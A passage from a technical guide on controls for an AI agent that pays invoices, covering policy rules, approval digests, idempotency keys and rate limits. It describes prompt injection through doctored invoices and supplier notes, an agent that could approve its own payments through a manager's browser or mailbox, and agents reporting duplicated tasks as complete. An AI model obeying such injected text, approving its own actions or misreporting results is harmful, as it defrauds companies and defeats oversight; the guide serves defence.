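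The main agent product built on Cedar is AgentCore Policy, which became generally available on March 3, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It checks every tool call that passes through Amazon's gateway and can turn rules written in English into Cedar. It also accepts Dogwood. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lets an agent transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned earlier in the same session, which stops the agent from paying an account number it made up. The rule is weaker than the example company's rule 3, because an agent that has been tricked could look up the account of a thief who is also a customer and then pay it.

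AgentCore's history rules also apply only within a session, and the calling program chooses the session ID. AWS warns that the calling program can reset a count by starting a new session, so a company can't use these rules to enforce a firm daily limit.

Open Policy Agent is a more general alternative, with its own language, Rego. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) notes that it works with many existing systems, such as Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of servers. Open Policy Agent may suit a company whose engineers already use it. A company with one agent and six rules may not need a policy language, since it can write the rules in ordinary code and test each one. A separate language is more useful when several agents share the rules or auditors who don't write code have to read them.

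### What rules cannot judge

The six rules compare a proposal with the company's records but can't establish whether those records are true. Suppose a real supplier bills $4,200 for 30 hours of repairs but worked only 20. The supplier, account and purchase order are correct, so the service pays. A rule could require a manager to confirm the work, but that transfers the judgment to the manager. An employee who sets up a fake purchase order with a friendly supplier could also submit invoices that pass every rule. Catching such fraud still requires separation of duties and audits.

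Nobody has a reliable method for writing a complete policy. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is especially hard for general-purpose agents, because each new request may require different permissions. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. But an agent that has just commented on a software issue may next have to summarize it, after it has already read text that could be hostile. A person or program must then revise the policy without being influenced by that text.

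An invoice agent is an easier case because its job rarely changes, but the company will still discover exceptions. Suppose one invoice in ten includes a delivery charge that isn't on the purchase order. Rule 5 would then refer 20 invoices a day to staff. The company might then allow invoices to exceed their orders by 2%. That would prevent most of the referrals, but it would also let a supplier add up to $84 to every $4,200 invoice without anyone checking.

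Language models can help turn a written policy into rules, but they make mistakes that a person following the policy would not. Yu and colleagues used a model to extract rules from the written policies of an airline and a retailer in a customer-service benchmark. Structural defects appeared in 36.7% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13.2% of those for the retailer. One policy told agents to authenticate the user before doing anything. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

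Automatic checks can repair or reject many of these rules. With the remaining rules in place, the share of the agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The checks examine only a rule's structure, so Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules against records of past work. The replay exposed one rule, in a separate development set, that would have refused 95.9% of the calls in tasks the agent had completed correctly.

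A company can do the same with its own invoices before it lets the service pay anything. AgentCore, for example, makes this easier with a mode that logs what a rule would have decided without enforcing it, as AWS's *Temporal policies* describes. One month of past invoices would give the example company about 4,000 test cases, and its staff already know how most of them turned out.

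## Getting human approval for an exact transaction

The example company's policy service refers a request to a person if it is a change that only a person may decide, such as new bank details, or a payment that fails one of rules 2 to 6. A $20,000 invoice therefore goes to a person even if everything else about it is in order. The service does not refer payments that fail rule 1, because no approver can overrule that rule.

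A referral is worthwhile only if the person can find out something the service can't. A manager can confirm that $20,000 of goods arrived, and a clerk can phone a supplier about a new bank account. If staff approve every referral of a certain kind without checking anything, the company should change the rule that causes those referrals.

The service should also limit what an approver can do. If the agent proposes an account that isn't on file, the approver can reject the payment or send it to the account on file. Paying the new account requires a separate change to the supplier record, after the phone call.

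### What the approver should see

For the $20,000 invoice, the approval screen could show:

| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Packaging supplier, `S-1042` | Supplier record |
| Account | Full number, ending 4417, unchanged for two years | Supplier record and its change history |
| Amount | $20,000.00, with $20,000.00 left on the order | The payment the service will send, beside the purchase order |
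| Source document | `INV-9107`, with a link to the original file | Invoice archive |
| Reason for referral | Rule 4: amount is over $5,000 | Policy service |

The information shown to the approver does not come from the agent's summary. An agent that has accepted a doctored invoice as genuine will probably describe the payment as routine, and an attacker can instruct the agent what to write.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the display affects people's decisions. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request gives the reviewer no reason to object.

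Eighty volunteers each judged 12 agent requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
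| Same facts, with the relevant events linked to a statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of linking those facts is uncertain, because only 20 people used each display and the adjusted difference between the last two displays ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The volunteers also saw far more bad requests than a finance clerk would, which may have kept them alert.

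The change history on the approval screen serves the same purpose as the log in this experiment. An approver who sees only a correct payee and amount can't tell that someone replaced the supplier's account number yesterday.

People can miss important details in a long record of everything the agent did. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but consequential errors when they had to read an agent's detailed steps and summaries. Technical commands are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found 31 that involved uninformative approval prompts, such as one that showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

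### Binding the approval to a digest

The payment may come hours after the approval, and in between someone can change what the service is about to pay. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guarded Commits* why agents make this worse. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a company's code typically held the credential that put it into effect. With an agent, a person may review the change in one place while the agent holds the credential in another, and nothing necessarily connects the review to the credential.

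The policy service can connect them with a digest, a short fingerprint of a proposal's exact content that changes if any detail changes:

1. The service completes the proposal with the account number from the supplier record and writes all the fields in a fixed order and format.
2. It runs a standard hash function, such as SHA-256, on that text to produce the digest.
3. The approver sees the same fields. If the approver accepts, the service stores the digest with the approver's identity and an expiry time.
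4. Just before paying, the service builds the payment again from the live records and computes a new digest.
5. If the two digests match, the service marks the approval as used and pays. If they differ, it doesn't pay, and refers the new version.

Suppose the $20,000 payment is due to go out at four o'clock. That afternoon, a clerk receives a forged letter about the supplier's bank details and replaces the real account number in the accounting system with the thief's. The digests below are invented and shortened.

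| Time | Event | Account | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The service shows the payment to a manager | Ending 4417 | `3f9a…` |
| 10:05 | The manager approves it | Ending 4417 | `3f9a…` |
| 14:00 | The clerk overwrites the account number | Ending 9023 | |
| 16:00 | The service rebuilds the payment | Ending 9023 | `c71e…` |

The digests don't match, so the payment doesn't go through. The manager gets a new referral showing an account number that changed two hours earlier.

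The agent's proposal contained the reference `S-1042-A` throughout, and only the number it referred to changed. If the service had computed the digest from the agent's fields alone, the two digests would have matched, and the service would have paid the thief with a genuine approval on file.

Jing found a similar mistake in the governance system for Windows commands. The first version checked a digest of the requested action but not of the file that would run, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then swap it for another. The fix was to check the file's exact content just before execution. In Jing's test of 31 attacks against the approval step, this raised the number of altered items blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%). With so few cases, the true rate for the fixed system could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 97%.

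Another of Jing's bugs let an agent use an approval more than once. With single-use approvals, the system blocked 100% of reused approvals, up from 77.8%. The bug had been easy to miss because the system's records of reused approvals looked normal, and it appeared only when Jing replayed a used approval. In the fixed version, the program that carries out the action also marks the approval as used. A single-use approval doesn't by itself guarantee a single payment, because the service might resend a request after losing the bank's reply.

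*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon researchers that applies the same idea to software builds. An agent can edit the file of build commands, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash of the exact bytes the person read, so any edit invalidates it. The hash also covers other files the build file includes and scripts it calls, much as the payment digest has to cover the account number behind `S-1042-A`.

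European payment law has a similar rule for customers who authorize electronic payments remotely. According to text quoted by the EBA, the EU's banking authority, the payer must know the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, according to another EBA page. A code tied only to those details would still match if someone moved $10,000 from one payee in the batch to another, so the example company's digest for a batch should include the amount and account number of every payment.

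An approver who corrects an amount creates a new version of the transaction, which needs its own digest. In the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the approval record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the system can execute only the result. The record also identifies the evidence the reviewer saw and the policy version in force. The researchers tested the idea by reconstructing such records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. This suggests the records are practical to keep, but the test didn't measure how well they stop attacks on a working approval system.

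### Who can approve, and what happens if nobody answers

A digest shows that the payment hasn't changed but not who approved it, because anyone can compute one, including the agent. The protection therefore depends on keeping the approver's credential and the stored approvals where the agent can't reach them. L3M stores approvals where no agent session can write. PYMNTS reports that chief financial officers are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

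Approval is easy to get wrong when the agent works on the manager's own computer, because the agent may be able to approve the transaction itself. It can click the button if the approval page is open in a browser it controls, or follow an emailed approval link if it reads the manager's mailbox. To prevent this, the example company could require managers to approve on a separate phone or with a physical security key. Segregation of duties also applies, so the person who requested a change to a supplier's bank details shouldn't approve it.

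An agent could still persuade the approver. Jing notes that people can be persuaded, but does not measure how often an agent could persuade someone to grant wider access.

If nobody answers an approval request, the service should refuse the transaction. Otherwise, a thief could send a doctored invoice just before a holiday and wait for the approval period to run out. Jing's system denies an unanswered request after a fixed time, and the record doesn't attribute the decision to any individual. L3M also rejects by default when no person is present, although its users can change that setting.

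When approval requests expire, some legitimate suppliers will get their money late. With invoices due in 30 days, the example company could allow two working days for a decision, remind the manager after one and then notify a deputy. If the request still expires, the agent can submit it again.

### Approving without looking

A common objection to human approval is that people stop reading what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 80 reports in which users had let the agent approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider this approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Banks face the same problem with staff who check AI systems that are usually right. "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks," Patrick Hall of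 George Washington University told American Banker in *Another potential AI problem*.

The market research firm IDC has similarly warned finance departments that large volumes of decisions overwhelm reviewers, and that long periods without problems make them less alert. It recommended showing the AI's information beside the original documents and reserving prominent warnings for real exceptions. Cyprus Mail reports that 24% of organizations in IDC's survey had finance agents in production. Depending on the task, 70% to 74% of finance and accounting respondents either reviewed exceptions only or kept people involved in most decisions. Because that figure combines the two practices, it doesn't measure how many companies check most payments.

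The size of the problem at the example company depends mostly on how many payments it refers for approval. A careful check, in which the approver opens the invoice and compares it with the order, might take two minutes.

| Approvals a day | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|
| 200 (every invoice) | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 20 (one invoice in ten) | 40 minutes |

Approving all 200 invoices would take one person almost the whole working day. That person would be under constant pressure to go faster, and could clear them all in about 27 minutes by spending eight seconds on each.

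*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds per action, and approved 40.3% of the actions outside the task.

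This was still the safest of the three designs Yan tested. It blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 53.9% when a model decided which actions to refer. When people set their own rules in advance, the figure was only 39.6%. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. They received fewer prompts than the people who decided on everything, so fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveler might well want the lounge pass. The sessions were also too short to show what happens after hours of approvals.

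Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the workload grows. When reliability began to fall after 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan had no data from real reviewers. Turan also excludes cases such as bank fraud, where someone can eventually establish the truth.

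The simulation illustrates a plausible attack in which a fooled agent submits dozens of harmless referrals before the fraudulent one. The policy service can make this attack harder by putting account mismatches at the top of the queue.

ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 1,500 US workers. Those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little. These figures are self-reported, and the workers' jobs may have differed in other ways.

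*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring whether approvers are paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. The example company could add one fake referral a day, with a wrong account number, that the service would never pay. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing ones who don't benefit from an approval. A clerk whose manager judges them on how quickly invoices clear has a reason to check them less carefully.

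### Reviewing every payment or only exceptions

Rules catch only the problems that someone anticipated, and payments are hard to reverse, so there is a case for having a person approve every outgoing payment. Yan's results suggest that even quick, inattentive review stops some unwanted actions. A manager might also spot a supplier who bills 30 hours for 20 hours of repairs, but a clerk in accounts payable usually won't know how long the repairs took. To catch that kind of error, the company would have to send each invoice to the person who ordered the work.

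The case for reviewing only exceptions is that it saves people's time for decisions where their judgment can help. The service has already checked the other 180 invoices against the supplier record and purchase order, and a clerk would probably repeat those checks less reliably. Hossain and colleagues also tested a software gate that blocked suspicious actions without asking anyone. For one agent, the gate cut runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100.

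Similarly, L3M by default reviews an action only if nobody can undo it and no preset limit restricts its reach. Even then, it asks a person only when the agent and a reviewing model can't agree. An automatic payment at the example company can't be undone, but the service limits it to $5,000 and a known account.

For a company with 200 invoices a day, reviewing exceptions is probably the better choice if someone also checks a random sample of the automatic payments. Checking ten a day would add 20 minutes to the 40 that the referrals take. If 5% of automatic payments had a fault that the rules missed, the sample would include at least one faulty payment on 40% of days and in 92% of five-day weeks. A company that makes only ten payments a day has little reason not to review them all, since that would also take 20 minutes.

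## Making sure one authorization has one effect

A single-use approval can still lead to two payments. Suppose the example company's policy service sends the bank a request for a $4,200 payment, and the bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. To the service, this looks the same as a request that never reached the bank. Sending the request again may result in the supplier getting $8,400, but not sending it again may leave the supplier with nothing.

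Network software has always been at risk of repeating an action, but agents add more ways for this to happen. An agent may treat a timeout as a failure and try again, or revise its plan and include a step it has already taken. Two copies of an agent working in parallel may process the same invoice. After a crash, an agent may resume from notes it saved before making a payment, and pay again.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents propose an action again when the outcome of the first attempt is uncertain. The study gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes, and created the uncertainty in one of four ways. Across 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time.

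| Source of the uncertainty | Rate of repeated proposals |
|---|---|
| Lost reply | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

A repeated proposal isn't always a mistake, because a failed attempt needs a retry. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) counted actual duplicates rather than repeated proposals, in 25,930 test episodes with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. The agents were instructed to do everything exactly once. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they looked up the result before retrying.

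The same models did much worse when looking up the result couldn't help. When the first request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, they created a duplicate in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, and the agent saw no error that might have prompted a check. In these two situations, the choice of model mattered much less than whether the receiving service could recognize a repeated request. Agents also reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so staff can't rely on an agent's summary to find duplicates.

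### The $500 transfer

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who confirms one transfer of $500:

1. A server issues a single-use token for the transfer.
2. The agent uses the token, the $500 moves, and the server marks the token as used.
3. The reply gets lost.
4. The agent asks to make the transfer again.
5. The server would reject the old token, but it has no record that the user's confirmation is used up, so it issues a new one.
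6. The agent uses the new token, and another $500 moves.

The server had limited the use of each token, and neither was used twice, but it had not limited the use of the confirmation behind them. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, in which an authorization is used more often than it allows even though each token is used only once. It is unrelated to log replay, in which someone reruns recorded decisions to check them.

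Semantic replay can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also provoke it. For example, a dishonest supplier could email the agent to claim that a payment never arrived and ask for it again.

The six payment rules don't reliably prevent duplicate payments. Until the bank confirms the $4,200 payment, the accounting system may still list the invoice as open and show $4,200 left on the purchase order. A second proposal for the same invoice would then pass every rule.

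### How CapLease counts authorizations

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a permanent record of each authorization and counts how often it has been used. Three things identify an authorization:

- The action: who authorized it, the operation, all its details and what it affects, written in a standard form so that equivalent requests match.
- The confirmation: an identifier for the particular occasion on which the user agreed.
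- The budget: how many times the action may happen, which is usually once. It counts executions, not dollars.

CapLease also records which agent, session and task may use the authorization, but it doesn't use these details to identify the authorization, so an agent that restarts in a new session can't get a second authorization from the same confirmation.

Each permitted use goes through three states:

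1. Issued: CapLease creates the record. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record.
2. Prepared: a program claims the use just before calling the bank. The database lets only one program do this, even if several try at once. CapLease then computes an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request doesn't repeat its effect.
3. Committed: the bank returns a receipt with the same key, and CapLease records that the action is complete.

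If the program crashes after step 2, it continues from the prepared state and sends the same key again. A user can revoke an authorization only while it is in the issued state, because after that the payment may already have been sent.

These steps give a limit on the number of effects:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ uses issued ≤ budget

An admission is a use's move from the issued state to the prepared state. The proof starts with the number of uses issued. The database holds only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, and that record contains no more uses than the budget allows, so CapLease can't issue more than that. Each use can move to the prepared state only once, so admissions can't exceed the uses issued. Every attempt at an admitted use carries the same key, so effects can't exceed admissions if the bank acts on each key at most once.

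If the bank ignores the key, resending a payment after a lost reply can pay the supplier twice, even though CapLease still limits how many payments it admits.

The proof also assumes that the database never returns to an earlier state. If the company restored last night's backup, the record of this morning's payments would disappear, and the service could issue them again. Each confirmation must also keep the same identifier if it is sent more than once. Otherwise, a manager who clicks "approve" twice on a slow page could authorize two payments.

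The example company can build the same records into its policy service. Automatic payments have no human confirmation, so the invoice can take its place, with one authorization per invoice or per agreed installment. The $4,200 payment would then go as follows:

| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The service claims the payment and sends it to the bank with a key | Prepared |
| 9:01 | The bank pays, but its reply gets lost | Prepared |
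| 9:03 | The agent proposes the payment again, and the service replies that it is in progress | Prepared |
| 9:05 | The service resends the request with the same key, and the bank returns the original result | Committed |

At 9:03 the service doesn't apply the six rules again. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a program that missed the first answer gets back the recorded verdict and the current status.

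### Tests of CapLease

Xu and colleagues ran the 4,036 repeated proposals from their agent tests against several designs. A system that tracked only individual tokens blocked every attempt to reuse an old token but issued a new one for every repeated request. CapLease issued no extra authorizations and allowed no duplicate effects.

CapLease was also compared with three published systems that check whether an action is permitted. Those systems let through between 1.1% and 11% of unauthorized first actions, and all three allowed every repeat under a fresh authorization. CapLease's counting on its own stopped the repeats but not the unauthorized first actions. A company therefore needs both kinds of check, which in the example company are the six rules and the record of authorizations.

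The researchers tested crash recovery by killing and restarting the program on 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. No duplicates occurred when the receiving system honored the key. When it didn't, a crash between the effect and the receipt caused a duplicate, consistent with the proof.

Another test covered the standard form for actions. If CapLease doesn't match two differently written requests for the same action, an agent can get a second authorization by rewording the first request. CapLease can also block a legitimate payment by wrongly matching it to a different one. The researchers wrote 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs of distinct ones. Writing separate rules for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that CapLease missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. It treated none of the distinct pairs as equivalent, although with 324 pairs the true error rate could still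 be nearly 1%.

A more conventional design, which Xu and colleagues call a Server Ledger, prevented every duplicate in the tests, as CapLease did. The server keeps the same records in both designs, but CapLease sends the agent's software a signed copy of the authorization, while the Server Ledger sends only a reference to the records. The protection therefore comes from the permanent records rather than from a new kind of token, so the example company needs only a database table in its policy service. CapLease's steps took less than a millisecond on average, so speed isn't an obstacle.

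The researchers tested their own design with simulated tools, so the perfect scores mainly show that the program does what the proof describes. The scores are weaker evidence of how the design would work with real banks, which may handle keys differently.

### Choosing and keeping the key

The idempotency key must stay the same when the service retries a payment and differ between separate payments. AWS's *Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends computing it from the details of the operation and warns against using a timestamp or random value generated during the retry, since either would change the key.

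*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. This is risky for payments because a retry in the next block of time gets a new key, and so does a second agent that picks up the same invoice. A key based only on supplier and amount would wrongly treat January's and February's $2,500 rent as one payment. The example company should use the accounting system's record number for the invoice, plus an installment number where there is one.

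The policy service should generate the key for the bank, because models sometimes use the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the invalid key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt described it as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Li found no duplicates in 432 retries that reused the original key, but both agents that made up a new key for the retry caused a duplicate.

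To detect repeats, the service should look up the invoice as well as check the idempotency key in the agent's proposal, since the agent may send a second proposal for the same invoice with a different key.

Sometimes a new key is necessary, for example when a bank rejects a payment because the supplier's account is closed and the supplier later provides a new account. According to Liu and colleagues, a retry is justified if it carries the original key and the receiving system honors that key, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. The service should therefore keep the same key after a timeout and change it only after a final rejection.

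*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common HTTP header for sending idempotency keys. It was still a draft in October 2026, although Stripe, Adyen and other payment companies already use a header with that name. If a client retries a request that has already completed, the server should return a result consistent with the original request. If the original is still running, the server should return error 409, and if the same key arrives with different details, it should return error 422. Error 422 is useful for payments because it stops someone from changing the amount during a retry.

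Companies keep keys for very different lengths of time:

| Service | How long it keeps a key |
|---|---|
| Payabli, payments | 1 minute |
| Codat, accounting data | 90 minutes |
| Stripe, payments (version 1 of its API) | At least 24 hours |
| Lead Bank, banking | 48 hours |
| TrueLayer, payments | 30 days |

Once a key expires, the receiving service may treat a repeated request with that key as new. If the example company's connection failed at 5 p.m. on Friday and staff restarted the service at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours would have passed, and a bank that keeps keys for 48 hours could make the payment again if the request were resent. The policy service should keep its own record permanently and stop resending well before the bank's key expires.

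Version 1 of Stripe's API saves the first response to a key, even if it is a server error, and returns it for every retry with that key. After such an error, the policy service should look up the payment rather than assume it failed and try a new key.

### When the bank or accounting system has no keys

Some systems offer the same protection under another name. According to Intuit (2015), the accounting system QuickBooks Online accepts a RequestID and returns the first response again if it receives the same ID twice. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks, uses a message number called IMAD. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Format Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a bank unsure about an earlier message can resend it with a "Possible Duplicate" flag. Fedwire processes the message if the IMAD is new and rejects it if not.

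Builders have to find out which reference the system checks for duplicates. Fedwire messages also contain a "unique" end-to-end reference, the UETR, but Fedwire checks only its format, not whether it has been used before. Duplicate checks can also block legitimate payments. An SAP support article describes a company whose new system reused some message numbers from its old one, which triggered the bank's duplicate check. SAP suggests changing the numbering or asking the bank to reset its check.

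If there is no such reference, the service should check whether the first attempt took effect before trying again. Apideck's *Xero — Accounting API* warns that a request to create a batch of invoices in Xero, another accounting system, may time out after creating some or all of them. It advises developers to list the existing invoices before retrying.

Some payment networks return more precise responses. Cross River's *Error codes* covers FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service. One code means the original message doesn't exist, so the sender can resend it with the same identifier. Another means FedNow has the message but didn't process it, so the sender needs a new identifier. A third means the payment is still in progress and the sender should wait.

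Without a definite answer like these, looking up the payment can't rule out a duplicate. Li proves this by comparing a request that has failed with one that is slow. Until the slow request takes effect, every lookup gives the same result in both cases. Any program that eventually resends the failed request will therefore also resend the slow one if it is delayed long enough.

Waiting helps if the maximum delay is known. In Li's tests, when requests took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. Fedwire sends a final status by the close of business for payments it reports as pending, so the wait has a deadline.

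When the outcome remains uncertain, the service should stop and ask a person. An Oracle bank payment system, for example, moves payments that get no timely response to a pending queue, from which staff can resend them. AWS advises developers to turn off automatic retries for steps such as charging a card, unless the payment service accepts a key. This setting is easy to overlook because the software that sends requests may retry by itself. In Li's tests, adding such retries cut the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%.

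For a bank without keys, the example company could use this procedure:

1. Put the invoice's record number in the payment reference so that staff can find the payment later.
2. If no reply arrives, mark the payment as unknown, block further payments for that invoice, and count the $4,200 as spent.
3. Ask the bank for the status at intervals, without resending the payment.
4. If the next morning's bank statement doesn't settle the matter, have a person call the bank.
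5. Resend the payment only after the bank confirms that the first attempt has failed and can't still go through.

The drawback is that a supplier may occasionally get its money a day or two late. With invoices due in 30 days, that is usually much better than paying twice and asking for the money back.

### When two invoices are for the same debt

Idempotency keys prevent technical duplicates, in which software carries out one instruction twice, but not business duplicates, in which a company issues two instructions to pay one debt. Suppose a supplier emails invoice `INV-8831` for $4,200 and then mails a paper copy, which a clerk enters as `8831`. The accounting system now has two invoices with different record numbers, so the policy service creates two authorizations with different keys. Each authorization is carried out exactly once, but the supplier is paid twice and receives $8,400.

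Agents can cause the same problem. An agent that reads a shared mailbox may treat the invoice copy attached to a payment reminder as a new invoice, or misread a digit in a scanned invoice number.

Duplicate payments are a familiar source of business losses. The software vendor apexanalytix attributed 18% of the losses in its 2026 overpayment report to them, according to CFOtech's *Apexanalytix report says overpayments start beyond AP* (2026). The company sells services for finding such errors.

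Most accounting systems can warn about an invoice with the same company, supplier number, invoice number, date and amount as one already paid. But the check usually misses a duplicate if any of the five fields differs slightly, according to a blog post by the vendor TRG International (2018). AppZen's *Five types of hidden invoice duplicates that only AI can find*, also a vendor's account, describes cases that would be harder to match, such as a supplier that billed two divisions of a company for the same deliveries and suppliers that send several invoices and then one for the combined total.

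The example company's fifth rule already catches many of these. Once the company has recorded the first $4,200 payment, nothing remains on the purchase order, so the service refers the second invoice to a person. The rule doesn't help when a $50,000 annual order still has enough left to cover the second invoice. The service could ignore spaces, punctuation and prefixes when it compares invoice numbers, and refer any payment with the same supplier and amount as another in the past 60 days. Stripe's *Duplicate payments* also recommends receiving all invoices through a single system.

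These matches should lead to a referral rather than a denial, because two similar invoices are often both genuine. A cleaning firm that charges $2,500 every month would trigger the 60-day rule each time, so the company would have to exempt it or compare the service dates as well. A language model could read both invoices and flag pairs that seem to cover the same work, as long as it can only make the service's verdict stricter.

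## Setting rate limits and stop controls

Paying each invoice only once doesn't limit how many invoices the policy service pays. Suppose a software update at the example company reopens last year's 50,000 invoices and their purchase orders. The company paid those invoices before it built the service, so the service has no record of the payments. The agent finds the invoices and starts proposing payments. The suppliers and bank accounts are genuine, and the amounts fit the purchase orders. Only the $600,000 daily limit prevents the service from paying every invoice of $5,000 or less.

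### Counting every payment in one place

A limit works only if one program counts everything the limit covers. If the company runs three copies of the agent at month-end and each copy keeps its own total, together they can pay out $1.8 million under a $600,000 limit. An agent can also exceed the intended limit if it can pay through both the accounting system and the bank's website, each with a separate limit. With a single write path, every payment by every copy goes through the policy service, so one total covers them all. Restarting an agent doesn't reset that total, and the agent has no part in calculating it.

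*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar system for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, but reports no measured results. Everything a sub-agent spends also counts against its parent's budget, so the first agent and all the agents below it can't together spend more than the first agent's limit, however many there are.

The policy service can limit payments in four ways:

| Limit | Example | Problem it addresses |
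|---|---|---|
| Count | 40 payments an hour, with up to 10 at once | An agent or program that runs out of control |
| Value | $5,000 per payment and $600,000 a day | Large errors, and many small ones |
| Payee | $10,000 to any one bank account in seven days | One large bill split into several small ones |
| Time window | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on working days | Payments when nobody is there to stop them |

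The $5,000 and $600,000 limits come from the example company's policy, and the company could add the others. A payment should have to satisfy all of them. In Wang's system, by contrast, an agent can have several policies but needs to satisfy only one, so the loosest policy sets the effective limit.

When a payment exceeds the hourly rate, the service can delay it. Payments that exceed the other limits go to a person. A separate, looser limit on proposals would stop a faulty agent from filling the approval queue.

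Staff should also get a warning before a limit takes effect. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which covers spending on AI models rather than payments, gives a sample rule that emails users at 90% of their allowance and blocks them at 100%. For the example company, the warning would come at $540,000. New rules in that system are on by default, because nobody notices when someone forgets to switch a limit on.

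The service has to check limits before it makes a payment. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up an agent's use of resources after each action. The monitor can block further actions once the agent has exceeded its budget, but it can't stop a single action from exceeding it. Such overruns are sometimes unavoidable when running a model, because the cost may be unknown until the model finishes. The amount of a payment is known in advance, so the service can always check it first.

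### How a token bucket works

The token bucket is a common way to limit a rate. Its tokens are just a way of counting and are unrelated to access tokens. The example company's bucket holds up to 10 tokens. Each automatic payment uses one, and the service adds one every 90 seconds, or 40 an hour, until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, automatic payments wait until the service adds another token.

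Suppose 30 invoices arrive overnight and the agent proposes them all at 9:00. The service pays 10 immediately and the other 20 at 90-second intervals, finishing at 9:30. On an ordinary day, 200 invoices over eight hours average 25 an hour, so the bucket is rarely empty for long.

A simpler limit of 40 payments per clock hour would allow 40 at 9:59 and another 40 at 10:00. The bucket never allows more than 50 in any 60 minutes, which is the 10 it can hold plus the 40 the service adds per hour. Daily limits have the same weakness if they reset at midnight, since an agent could spend one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. Wang's daily limit covers the previous 24 hours instead.

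### How much can leave before someone stops it

These limits put a ceiling on what the service can pay between the moment something goes wrong and the moment payments stop. Let L be the limit per payment, B the burst (the number of tokens in a full bucket), R the rate at which tokens return, T the time it takes to stop, and D what remains of the daily cap. The service can make at most B + R × T payments, each of at most L, and the total can't exceed D:

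exposure ≤ the smaller of L × (B + R × T) and D

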